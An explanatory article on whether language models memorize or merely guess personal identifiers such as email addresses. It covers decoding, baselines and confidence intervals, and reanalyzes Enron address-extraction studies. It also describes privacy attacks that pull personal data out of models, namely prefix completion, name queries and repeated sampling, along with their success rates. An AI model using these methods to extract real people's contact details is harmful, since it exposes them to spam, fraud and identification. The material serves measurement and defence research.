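# Telling memorization from guessing when language models produce personal data

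## How a model can give a correct address it never memorized

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it copied from the web. These collections contain personal identifiers, which are strings that point to one person, such as email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. Models reproduce some of these strings. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, describe how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued a short snippet of web text with a real man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number. His details appeared on only six web pages. Findings like this led researchers to measure how often models leak personal data, usually by counting the correct identifiers a model produces.

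Many identifiers follow rules. Anyone who knows that a firm's email addresses have the form firstname.lastname can work out a new employee's address without having seen it, and so can a language model. Memorization means that a model gives a string a higher probability because that string was in its training data. Guessing means producing a correct identifier without having memorized it, whether from patterns, from clues in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) or by chance. A leakage rate that counts both overstates how much personal data the model revealed from its training data.

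### From probabilities to a string

A language model generates an address one token at a time rather than looking it up in a directory. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

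The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

P(string | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

Suppose Ilse Varnholt, an invented person, works at Brackwater Instruments, an invented company, and her email address is ilse.varnholt@brackwater.example. The prompt is "The email address of Ilse Varnholt at Brackwater Instruments is". Suppose also that the model splits the address into seven tokens and assigns each a probability: "ilse" (0.60), the dot (0.70), "varn" (0.90), "holt" (0.99), the @ sign (0.95), "brackwater" (0.90) and ".example" (0.80). The product, which is the probability of the whole address, is about 0.26. The two lowest probabilities are for "ilse", because the address might start with just an initial, and for the dot, because the first name might be followed by an underscore or no separator. After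 "varn", "holt" is nearly certain because the surname is in the prompt.

The rule for picking tokens is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Each of the seven tokens in Ilse's address has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding would print her address on every run. A study would record a hit, although the full string has only a 26% probability. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and would print the address in about one run out of four. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as one word's probability. A setting called temperature changes the lengths of the pieces. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44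 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

The decoding rule affects what a study finds. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example where greedy decoding matched a training passage for 36 tokens, then diverged permanently because the correct next token ranked second. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the complete passage with a probability of 16.2%. So greedy decoding can miss a string the model memorized, and it can also make a merely likely guess look certain.

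As Aboulalaâ points out, nothing in the training objective refers to the world, and a high probability means that a continuation is typical, not that it is true. A model could therefore produce the same address for Ilse Varnholt even if Brackwater had never hired her.

### Four routes to the same address

The first way to get Ilse's address right is recall. Perhaps a conference website listed it, the page went into the training data, and training raised the probability of that exact string. Recall is easiest to recognize when the identifier contains something that can't be predicted from the prompt. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) describes a model that was prompted with a person's name and correctly produced an address made of the surname and the digit 3, which the name does not imply.

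A model can copy Ilse's address from its prompt even if its training data contained no record of her. If the prompt is an email thread with her address in an earlier header, the model only has to repeat it. Components called induction heads partly explain how transformer models, the type in general use, do this. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found separate heads for copying single tokens and for copying whole words by meaning. When they disabled the token-level heads, models could no longer copy nonsense strings but could still translate words. Phone numbers and keys resemble nonsense strings, so copying them probably depends on the token-level heads too.

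A model can also copy just part of an answer from the prompt. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that many correct phone numbers followed prompts that already showed most of the digits, for example in a fax number from the same office. In the extreme case, the prompt supplies a whole text and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from other text, and the model repeated both at the same rate.

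A model can also infer an address from a pattern. Given Ilse's name, the domain brackwater.example (the part after the @ sign) and a colleague's address, tomas.reil@brackwater.example, it can fill in the local part (the part before the @ sign) of her address. The colleague's address need not be in the prompt. If the training data held two hundred Brackwater addresses but not hers, the model could have learned the company's convention from those. This case causes a good deal of confusion because the training data did help. But the help came from information about other people, so removing every mention of Ilse from the data would change nothing.

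Finally, a model can be right by chance. If Ilse's desk extension has four digits and the model prints four at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Sampling takes little compute, though, so the model can be run many times. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% for 10,000 tries at this extension.

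A model can combine several of these routes in one address. In ilse.varnholt7@brackwater.example, it might copy the domain from the prompt, build the name from a pattern and recall only the 7. Researchers who only mark whole addresses as right or wrong can't tell which parts the model recalled.

### How guessable different identifiers are

The fewer possible answers the prompt leaves, the more easily guessing can explain a correct one. The figures below are rough calculations that treat all candidates as equally likely.

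| Identifier | What is left to guess | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Work email, domain known | How the company arranges the name | About 10 |
| Personal email, domain unknown | Arrangement, provider, perhaps two digits | About 4,000 |
| US phone number, area code known | Seven digits | Up to 10 million |
| Random 128-bit key | Everything | About 3 × 10³⁸ |

Huang and colleagues listed 28 ways of turning a name into the local part of a work address, the part before the @ sign. Ten of them apply to a name with two parts. More than half of all addresses in their data followed recognizable patterns like these. A guesser who knows the company's convention usually needs only one try.

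Personal email addresses are harder to guess, but many follow common patterns. *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (2011) reports that 30% of the usernames in its sample joined the first and last name, and over 18% added digits, which often looked like a birth year. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a study of supposedly anonymized Google search data, found many Gmail addresses that followed the same patterns. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a generator of realistic fake addresses that combines names, initials, separators and birth-date digits with common providers such as Gmail, Outlook, Hotmail and Yahoo. For one person, ten arrangements of the name, four providers, and either no digits or one of 100 two-digit endings give 4,040 candidate addresses. Such a list would miss addresses based on a nickname.

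The order in the table depends on what the prompt reveals. If the prompt includes a phone number and the fax number differs only in its last digit, the fax number has ten candidates, the same as a work address. A work address would be harder to guess if Brackwater had a second Ilse Varnholt, because the company would have to break its own convention for one of them.

### What a correct answer is evidence of

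Suppose a model that had memorized Ilse's address would print it nine times out of ten, and a model that had never seen it would print it five times out of ten by following the convention. A correct answer is then only 1.8 times as likely with memorization as without, so it is weak evidence of memorization. A model has practically no chance of guessing a random key, so a correct key must have been recalled or copied from the prompt, and checking the prompt can rule out copying. The success rate expected without memorization is the baseline, and researchers have to estimate it separately because it can't be determined from the correct output alone.

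Finding the address in the training data does not prove that the model memorized it. Ilse's address may have appeared once among billions of training tokens, and the model may have retained nothing of it but still produced it from the pattern. Cooper and colleagues argue more generally that generating a training string is evidence of memorization only if the string's probability exceeds that of comparable strings from outside the training data. They also warn that failing to extract a string does not show that the model hasn't memorized it.

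A correct guess can still harm the person it describes. Huang and colleagues name fraud and spam as the usual consequences of exposed email addresses, and a phishing message reaches Ilse whether the model memorized her address or guessed it. A phone number alone can be enough to identify someone. *Anonymous in Name Only* explains that looking up the number in a messaging app such as WhatsApp may reveal the owner's name and photograph. Information can also do harm by appearing in the wrong place. Wallace and colleagues raise the possibility of a customer service chatbot giving out a stranger's contact details.

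Whether the model recalled or guessed the address matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Deleting Ilse's record before training prevents the model from recalling her address but does little to stop it from guessing, whereas a filter that blocks personal addresses in the output works against both. The distinction also affects how much danger the model adds, since someone who already knows Brackwater's convention can guess her address without a model.

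### How researchers look for memorization

Extraction studies try to get a model to output strings from its training data. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 600,000 texts, picked out 1,800 to which the model gave an abnormally high probability (for example, far higher than a different language model did), and checked those by hand for passages from the training data. Studies of personal data more often target a particular identifier. In prefix completion, the prompt is the text that came before the identifier in the training data, which may well contain clues the model can copy. In a name query, the prompt names a person and asks for their address, which encourages the model to use a pattern. Luo and colleagues add a third type, a generic request that names no one, such as a request for a list of phone numbers. Terms vary across this literature. Huang and colleagues use "memorization"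 for success at prefix completion and "association" for success at name queries, whether or not the model could have guessed the answer.

In canary studies, researchers plant a made-up string, the canary, in the training data, such as a sentence containing an invented credit card number. They then test how likely the trained model is to produce it. Because the researchers drew the number at random, they know how many other numbers it could have been, and therefore the odds of guessing it. Many such studies report exposure, a score in bits for how highly the model ranks the canary among all those possibilities. The method requires control over the training, and results for a random number may not hold for an address built from a name.

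Membership inference tests whether a record the tester already holds was in the training data. Luo and colleagues explain that the methods work because models tend to be more confident on text they were trained on. The simplest test uses the probability the model assigns to the record. Others compare that probability with the one a second model assigns, or with the probabilities of slightly altered copies of the record. A very predictable record can score highly under the simplest test without having been in the data, so the false-positive rate, the share of outside records that a test wrongly flags, is as important as the number of training records it catches.

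### The Enron corpus

Much of the evidence on email addresses comes from one company, Enron, a Houston energy firm that collapsed in December 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published Enron employees' email during the investigation that followed. The Library of Congress catalog record *Enron email dataset* (2015) describes about half a million messages from about 150 users, mostly senior management.

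Other counts exist because there are several versions of the dataset. According to Berry, Browne and Signer's *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (2007), the regulator first posted 1.5 million emails, and the improved version that Carnegie Mellon University distributes has 517,431. In *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (2004), Klimt and Yang started with 619,446 messages and kept 200,399 after removing computer-generated folders, many of which held duplicates.

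Researchers use the corpus because it is real correspondence that is already public. Huang and colleagues note that collecting phone numbers or home addresses would create new privacy risks and require the owners' consent, while email addresses are easy for a program to find and check. The corpus is also part of the Pile, a large public training collection, so anyone can verify that an address was in the training data of a model trained on the Pile, such as the GPT-Neo models they tested.

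The Enron email data is an awkward choice for studying guessing. The company's addresses follow the form firstname.lastname@enron.com so regularly that Huang and colleagues excluded them from their test, reasoning that a model could simply apply the pattern. Some of that regularity may be artificial. According to the Library of Congress record, the curators who cleaned the data replaced invalid addresses, where they could, with ones of the form user@enron.com derived from a recipient's written name.

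The Enron corpus is still in use. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of privacy risks after further training, describes a benchmark that takes addresses from Enron emails and derives each person's name from the local part, so that alice.smith becomes Alice Smith. The name in the question therefore already contains most or all of the local part. The study adds controlled variants to distinguish addresses a model recovers because it was exposed to them from those it can recover through the general link between names and addresses.

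## Three ways to estimate what guessing alone would achieve

Ilse Varnholt's address either was in a model's training data or was not, so nobody can observe how the same model would have answered in the other case. Researchers therefore estimate the baseline from a comparison that changes one thing. They can have someone guess from the same clues without the model, train another model without the record, or give the same model prompts of the same form about people who were not in its training data. These comparisons measure slightly different things, and the work required ranges from writing a short program to millions of hours of computing.

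### Removing the model

The guesser in this comparison gets everything in the prompt but can't query the model. For Ilse, that means her name, her employer and the domain. The guesser could be a short program that always writes firstname.lastname. If the program does as well as the model, the model's success rate alone isn't evidence of memorization.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, turn the idea into a formula. They call the person trying to extract the data the adversary, and define the adversary's advantage as

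advantage = success with access to the model − best possible success without it

Success is the share of identifiers in the training data that the adversary is expected to name. The adversary may submit only as many identifiers as the data contains, which rules out listing every possible string. Even without access to the model, the adversary knows how the developers trained it and what kind of text they used.

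Nobody can compute the second term exactly, because it is the score of the best possible guesser. A real guesser can at most match that score, so subtracting a real guesser's score gives an upper limit on the advantage. The weaker the guesser, the more leakage the study will report. In their own experiments, Lukas and colleagues used a different baseline, the model before they trained it on private text.

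Good guessing can account for nearly all of an attack's success. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) examines attacks on models trained on tables of personal records. The attacker knows most of a record and uses the model to infer a missing value, such as the person's race. Statisticians routinely fill such gaps from general patterns in the data, which is called imputation. They choose the value t for which Pr(t | the known values) is highest.

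Jayaraman and Evans trained a neural network to impute values from records of the same kind, and compared it with black-box attacks, which can only query the target model. For race in census data, imputation was right 82% of the time and the best attack 83%. Always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, more often than the other three attacks. The best attack was partly imputation, since it multiplied the imputed probabilities by the model's confidence. Across the four attributes they tested, it beat imputation by at most five percentage points, for gender in the census data.

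The result depended on how much data the guesser had. In another test, each method picked the 100 people it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 records to learn from, about 62% of imputation's picks were correct, compared with about 60% for the black-box attack. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24% and the black-box attack to 33%, while an attack that inspected the model's internal neurons still reached 50%. The model supplied general statistics that the guesser lacked. Jayaraman and Evans found that most such attacks work equally well on people outside the training data, so an attack can beat a poorly informed guesser without using any memorized record.

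Email addresses raise the same problem. If a model learned Brackwater's address convention from Ilse's colleagues, it will seem to have leaked her address when compared with a guesser who doesn't know the convention, but not when compared with one who does. This comparison is easy to run because it needs no second model, but it measures how much the model helps an attacker who already knows a certain amount.

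### Removing the record

To find out what Ilse's own record contributed, researchers can train models with it and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training example x as

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The score is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. The formula uses averages because the score varies with the rest of the training data and with random choices made during training.

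Training a new set of models for every example would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues used one set for all the examples. They trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any given document, about 100 of the models were trained on it and about 300 were not. They repeated this for three collections of news, web and Wikipedia text.

Text that follows a common pattern gets a low score, as it should. In the news collection, a template article about new stock options scored 0.036, because the data contained near copies and models could fill in the template without having seen that particular article. An unusual text in capital letters scored 0.65. Like the template article, Ilse's address would score near zero if the model could build it from a convention it had learned from her colleagues' addresses.

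A low score can have other causes too. Zhang and colleagues found low scores for very difficult text, which even the models trained on it failed to learn. Repetition also lowers the score. If a conference website, a press release and a staff list all gave Ilse's address, removing one of them would change little, so the score would show almost no memorization even though the model had learned the address from those pages. For personal data, researchers therefore need to remove every record that contains the person's identifier.

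The main obstacle is computing time. The 400 models had about 112 million parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than commercial models have. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) report in *Hubble* that training one model with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor). Training 400 such models would take about three million GPU-hours.

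Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models. They trained the standard model in each pair on ordinary web text, and the perturbed model on the same text with extra passages mixed in. These included biographies of invented people, with birthplaces, email addresses and ID numbers. Each biography appeared between 0 and 256 times, chosen at random. The standard models could sometimes give a person's nationality from the name alone, even though the biographies weren't in their training data. Their accuracy therefore shows how much a model trained on ordinary text can guess.

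The perturbed models gave higher probabilities than the standard models even to biographies that the draw had left out, because they had learned the format from the included ones. Simply comparing the two models would therefore count that improvement as memorization. Using the left-out biographies as the baseline avoids this error, because the same perturbed model can be tested on both sets.

*TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained in the same way on a random split of the data, gives an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual effect. The estimate is noisy because it depends on one split and two training runs. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure called contextual memorization, which requires a model trained on a string to predict it better than models trained without it ever do during training.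 This requirement is stricter than the counterfactual one, so the score is a lower bound on counterfactual memorization.

### A substitute that needs no retraining

Even one retraining is out of reach for most people who want to test a finished model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the model and a sample of its training text. If s is the string and p is the text that came before it in the training data, the metric is

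P(s | p) ÷ average of P(s | q) over many random passages q

A high ratio means the string is much more likely after its own prefix than after other text. A string that is likely in many contexts, such as the name of a large country, gets a low ratio. To count as memorized, a string must also be reasonably likely after its own prefix, with a probability above 1% for strings of four tokens. Tiwari and colleagues set the threshold for the ratio by averaging it over stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". They used 5,000 random passages per string in their large tests.

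They first checked the metric against counterfactual memorization. They chose 50 sequences from Wikipedia text that ended in a name, and for each one they retrained a 124-million-parameter model without that sequence. The ratio and the counterfactual score had a correlation of 0.71 and a rank correlation of 0.65. Experiments with planted text, which took more than 350 small models, gave similar evidence. They then tested two families of larger models, OPT and Llama. In the largest of these models, between 55% and 90% of the strings that would have counted as memorized under an earlier criterion failed the new test, with the highest share for short names.

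Fifty sequences and small models are weak evidence for judging any single string. Tiwari and colleagues describe the ratio as a way of ranking strings. They say that their threshold does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate, and that the method may not carry over to models further trained as assistants.

A more basic problem for name-based addresses is that the random passages don't mention Ilse. After a random paragraph, the probability of her address is perhaps one in a trillion. After the prompt with her name and employer, it was 0.26 in the earlier example. The ratio is about 260 billion, and it would be just as high if the model had never seen her address and had followed the convention. The metric filters out strings that are common everywhere, but not an address like hers, which is predictable only from her name. A fair baseline needs prompts with equally good clues about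 someone else.

### Changing the person

Researchers can get such prompts by asking the same model about people whose records were not in its training data. Alongside the prompt about Ilse, they might use one about a colleague who joined Brackwater after the developers had collected the data. The model can't have memorized the newcomer's address, so a correct answer must be a guess. The difference between the two groups is the excess:

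excess = success rate on members − success rate on controls

Cooper and colleagues call this difference the calibrated memorization rate and build a formal test on the same comparison. In one experiment, they gave OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in that data and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of those passages and for 1.84% of comparable passages from articles dated after the training data ended. Guessing could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent extraction, and the excess was 5.7 points. When the model had to produce 50 tokens instead of ten, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing explained very little.

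The excess has a ceiling. If a model gets 80% of the controls right, then even perfect recall of every member could add only 20 points. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, divide by that ceiling. They study artificial tables of records that imitate real ones, but the formula applies equally well to email addresses:

normalized excess = (success rate on members − success rate on controls) ÷ (1 − success rate on controls)

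In one example, an attacker gets 90 of 100 guesses right about people in the training data and 80 of 100 right about controls. The excess is 10 points out of a possible 20, so the normalized excess is 50%.

The normalized excess can also be read as an estimate of the share of members' addresses the model memorized, including those it could have guessed anyway. Suppose the model memorized a share m of the addresses and always gets those right, and it guesses the rest with the success rate g that it achieves on controls. Its success rate on members is then m + (1 − m)g, and solving this for m gives the normalized excess. This interpretation holds only if the memorized addresses are about as guessable as the others.

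A small excess can also result from a poor attack, which is not evidence that the data is safe. Giomi and colleagues therefore run a third attack that guesses at random, and they discard the result if the main attack fails to beat it.

Changing the person takes little computing, because the researchers only have to run more prompts, but suitable controls are hard to find. If the controls work for companies whose conventions the model doesn't know, their addresses are harder to guess and the excess comes out too high. If some of their addresses were in the training data, the excess usually comes out too low.

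### Why the comparisons can disagree

The comparisons remove different amounts of information. A guesser without the model lacks everything the model learned in training, including company conventions. A model trained without Ilse's record lacks only that record, so it can still use the conventions. Control prompts also leave the conventions available, but they give an average over a group of people, which depends on how well the controls match the members.

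If a model has learned Brackwater's convention but the guesser lacks it, removing the model produces a gap even if the model memorized no addresses. The other two comparisons produce no gap in this case. Conversely, a program that always applies the convention correctly may outscore a model that sometimes writes an underscore instead of a dot, making the gap zero or negative even if the model memorized some addresses.

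Removing the record and changing the person should give similar averages if the controls match well. But if an address occurs in several documents and the researchers remove only one, the retrained model can still learn the address from the others, so retraining gives a lower estimate of memorization than the controls do.

Removing every copy of the record from the training data comes closest to the definition of memorization, because it isolates the effect of that record. For large models, changing the person is usually the practical approximation. Removing the model is the right comparison for deciding whether the model helps an attacker, provided the guesser knows what a real attacker would know.

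### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, researchers ask a model for the work email addresses of 1,000 members and 1,000 matched controls, and every prompt includes the domain. The model gets 450 of the members and 400 of the controls right. A program that applies the most likely naming rule gets 430 of the members right.

A study without a baseline would report that the model leaked 45% of the addresses. The excess over the controls is 45% − 40% = 5 points, and the normalized excess is 5/60, or 8.3%. The excess over the program is only 2 points.

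Chance affects these rates, so the excess needs a confidence interval. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The 95% interval for the excess extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points, either way, so it runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points. That is some evidence that the model memorized addresses, but it leaves the number very uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many people in each group.

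The researchers can learn more from the same answers by separating addresses that follow a recognizable pattern from those that don't, such as addresses with a nickname or an unexplained digit. Suppose each group has 600 people whose addresses follow a pattern and 400 whose addresses don't.

| Addresses | Model, members | Model, controls | Program, members | Excess (95% interval) | Normalized excess |
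|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 | 5.0 points (0.7 to 9.3) | 8.3% |
| Patterned | 420 of 600 | 398 of 600 | 430 of 600 | 3.7 points (−1.6 to 8.9) | 10.9% |
| Off-pattern | 30 of 400 | 2 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 7.0 points (4.3 to 9.7) | 7.0% |

The off-pattern addresses are the strongest evidence of memorization, although they account for only 30 of the 450 correct answers. The model almost never guesses such an address, so guessing would produce only about 2 of the 30, and any one of them very probably came from the training data. The full 450 include about 50 more correct answers than guessing would produce, but we can't tell from the totals which 50 they are. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about their Wikipedia passages: we can't tell from the comparison whether the model memorized a particular one.

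For the patterned addresses, the interval includes zero but also reaches almost 9 points, so the model may still have memorized some of them. When a model can guess two thirds of the answers, a test with 600 people per group is too small to detect a modest amount of memorization.

The split also explains why the model leads the program by only 2 points overall. The program gets 430 patterned addresses right and the model gets 420. But the model also gets 30 off-pattern addresses right, while the program gets none because it can only apply a rule. The overall lead combines these two differences, so it understates how many addresses the model got right that the program could never have produced.

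The program can also check the controls. If it got 430 of the members right but only 380 of the controls, the controls' addresses would be 5 points harder to guess, and this mismatch could account for the entire excess.

Very small counts need a different interval because the usual formula can include negative success rates, which are impossible. For 2 correct answers out of 400, it gives a range from −0.2% to 1.2%. Giomi and colleagues use the Wilson interval, whose midpoint is (successes + z²/2) ÷ (trials + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%, still well below the 7.5% success rate on members.

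Researchers should choose the rule for sorting addresses before they look at the results, and apply the same rule to members and controls. If they try many ways of dividing the data, they will eventually find a subgroup with a large gap by chance.

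## Enron addresses: the model against a simple rule

In 2022, Huang and colleagues prompted three versions of GPT-Neo for the email addresses of people in the Enron corpus, and compared the results with those of a program that guesses addresses from a list of naming patterns. When the prompt included the domain, the program usually beat the models. When the prompt gave only a name, even the best model got very few addresses right, but most of these were probably memorized. The two results are compatible because a domain is much harder to guess than a local part (the text before the @).

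### The addresses and the rule

The test used GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. Huang and colleagues collected the email addresses that appear in the body text of Enron messages and looked up the owners' names in a database at the University of California, Berkeley. They dropped enron.com addresses, domains that appear fewer than three times in the corpus, and names with more than three parts. That left 3,238 name-address pairs. For each person, the model generated 100 tokens with greedy decoding, and the researchers counted the first email address in the output as its answer.

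The rule-based program uses the 28 patterns mentioned earlier: one for single names, ten for two-part names and 17 for three-part names. Without examples, it writes the first initial and the surname, or just the name if the person has only one. If it has examples from the same domain, it identifies the pattern of each, ignores patterns that don't fit the number of parts in the name it is given, and uses the most common of the rest. If none fits, it goes back to the first initial and surname.

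For Ilse Varnholt, the rule without examples would produce ivarnholt@brackwater.example, which is wrong. Given her colleague's address, tomas.reil@brackwater.example, it would produce the correct address, ilse.varnholt@brackwater.example.

### When the prompt gives the domain

In this test, the model and the rule both had the person's name, the domain and up to five other people's addresses at that domain. The table shows the share of the 3,238 addresses that each got right.

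| Examples | 125M model | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99% | 16.55% | 11.77% | 15.75% |
| One | 14.14% | 30.17% | 30.54% | 42.90% |
| Two | 19.95% | 33.51% | 35.73% | 45.46% |
| Five | 21.28% | 35.05% | 37.06% | 46.85% |

With five examples, the largest model got 1,200 addresses right (37.06%) and the rule got 1,517. With just one example, the rule beat the best score of any model. A study that reported only the model's 37.06% would seem to have found a serious leak, but the rule is a short program that does better without access to the model.

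The models outscored the rule only once, when the 1.3-billion-parameter model, given no examples, got 536 addresses right and the rule got 510, a lead of 0.8 points. Memorization could explain the lead, but so could the weakness of the rule, which in this case uses the same address format for every company. The model may have learned a company's real convention from other people's addresses, since every domain in the test appears at least three times in the corpus. A single example of the convention raises the rule's score from 15.75% to 42.90%, so guessing from the correct conventions would have easily beaten the model.

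The larger model's result also suggests that memorization did not produce the lead. That model reproduces more training text than the 1.3-billion-parameter model in other tests, yet it scored only 11.77% here. Much of the shortfall was unrelated to memory, since the model got the local part right for 571 people but gave the wrong domain for 190 of them, even though the right domain was in the prompt.

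The models may have memorized some addresses even in the other rows, where the rule leads. With five examples, the largest model gave 1,200 correct answers. Of these, 17 (0.5% of the 3,238 pairs) fit none of the 28 patterns, so the rule could not have produced them. The model may have memorized some of the other 1,183 as well, but it could also have guessed them.

An address that occurs more often in the corpus is easier to memorize but no easier to guess from a name. The median address in the test set occurs 6 times. Among the largest model's correct answers with the domain known, the median was between 7 and 9, depending on the number of examples. This suggests that memorization did not produce a large share of these answers, because the median should then have been clearly higher.

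Even a control group might not have shown whether memorization raised the model's score. With 3,238 people in each group and success rates near 37%, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the test would probably not detect a one-point gain.

### When the prompt gives only the name

Leaving out the domain makes guessing much harder, so even a small amount of memorization becomes visible. The largest model got at most one address right with each plainly worded name query. With a prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email, it got 40 right, or 1.24%. Beam search, a decoding method that follows several continuations at once, raised the number of correct answers to 47.

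Huang and colleagues then used the header prompt for an equal number of people from the Berkeley database whose addresses do not appear in the training corpus. The success rate fell to 0.19%, or about 6 people. If the two groups' addresses were equally hard to guess, about 34 of the 40 correct answers exceed what guessing would produce. The excess is 1.05 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.5.

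Of the 40 correct addresses, 36 fit one of the 28 naming patterns and 4 do not. If only the off-pattern addresses count as memorized, the model seems to have memorized 4 addresses rather than 34.

The patterns describe only the local part, though, and here the model had to supply the domain too. In the earlier example, where the prompt named Ilse's employer, a correct answer was only 1.8 times as likely with memorization as without. Suppose the new prompt contains only her name, and a model that has never seen her address picks Brackwater's domain once in 200 tries. A correct guess is then 200 times rarer, so if a model that memorized the address does as well as before, a correct answer is 360 times as likely with memorization as without. The pattern in the local part shows only that someone who knew the domain could have guessed the address, so the model may still have recalled the whole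 string.

The model may also have recalled less than that. If a press release in the training data mentioned that Ilse works at Brackwater, the model could recall her employer and build the address from the convention, even if her address was not in the data. Comparing members with unseen addresses removes this kind of guess only if the training data reveals the employers of both groups equally often.

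The figure of 34 depends on how well the unseen addresses match the others. Huang and colleagues do not report whether they applied the same filters to both groups, or how the domains compare. The mix of domains could matter a great deal. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) found only 404 domains in a version of the list with 3,333 people. The 30 most common domains accounted for almost 45% of the people, and hotmail.com alone accounted for 288.

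A program that wrote the first initial, the surname and hotmail.com for everyone would get the domain right for 8.6% of the people on the list. If the initial-and-surname pattern were right as often at Hotmail as across all domains (15.75%), the program would get about 1.4% of the addresses completely right, slightly more than the model did. The real figure is probably lower, because many names are already taken at a large provider, so people add digits. But if the unseen group contained far fewer Hotmail users, that alone could explain much of the gap between 1.24% and 0.19%.

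How often the addresses occur in the corpus supports memorization here, unlike in the test with known domains. The addresses that the model got right from the header prompt occur a median of 20.5 times, compared with 6 for the whole set, and a mean of 184 times, compared with 26. Memorization is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the 40 answers, although the figure of 34, about 1% of the people in the test, is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

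### When the prompt is the original text

Among the tests that did not supply the domain, Huang and colleagues reported the highest rate for prefix completion. Given the 200 tokens preceding an address in the training data, the largest model got 285 addresses right, or 8.80%. With 50 tokens it got 5.47%. The smallest model never got much more than 1%.

Of the 285 correct addresses, 42 (1.3% of all pairs) fit none of the patterns. This is a cautious estimate of how many addresses the model memorized, but not a strict minimum. The model could have guessed some of the 42, for example if they used an obvious nickname, or copied them from an earlier header or signature in the prompt.

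The other 243 answers might be memorized, guessed or copied. The addresses that the model completed from 200 tokens occur a median of 30 times in the corpus, which suggests that memorization played a large part. But an address that occurs often is also more likely to appear twice in the same thread, where the model can copy it. Luo and colleagues later dealt with this problem by measuring how much of each identifier the prompt already contains.

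A control group is harder to find for prefix completion than for name queries, because people outside the training data have no training text to put in the prompt. Researchers would need similar emails from another source. Without such a comparison, the share of addresses the model memorized could be between roughly 1.3% and 8.8%.

### Later attacks on named people

Later researchers used larger models, more clues or more attempts. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Shao, Huang and colleagues repeated the name queries with models of up to 20 billion parameters. Kim, Yun and colleagues developed *ProPILE* (2023), a tool that lets people check whether a model gives out their details, and tried it on the details of 10,000 people from the Pile. Nakka and colleagues compared several attacks on Enron addresses, allowing each attack hundreds of queries per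 person. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), Nazare, Profico and colleagues tested prefix completion with addresses from web pages, then translated the prompts into four other languages.

| Study and model | In the prompt | Queries per person | Correct addresses | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, GPT-NeoX 20B | Name | 1 | 3.31% | None |
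| Kim and colleagues, OPT 1.3B | Name and other contact details | 5 | 0.29% | Another person's identifier, for probabilities only |
| Nakka and colleagues, GPT-J 6B | Name | 256 | 14.0% | None |
| Nakka and colleagues, GPT-J 6B | Original text | 256 | 39.0% | None |
| Nazare and colleagues, GPT-J 6B | Original text | 1 | 15.5% | None |
| Nazare and colleagues, GPT-J 6B | Translated text | 1 | 2.3–2.6% | None |

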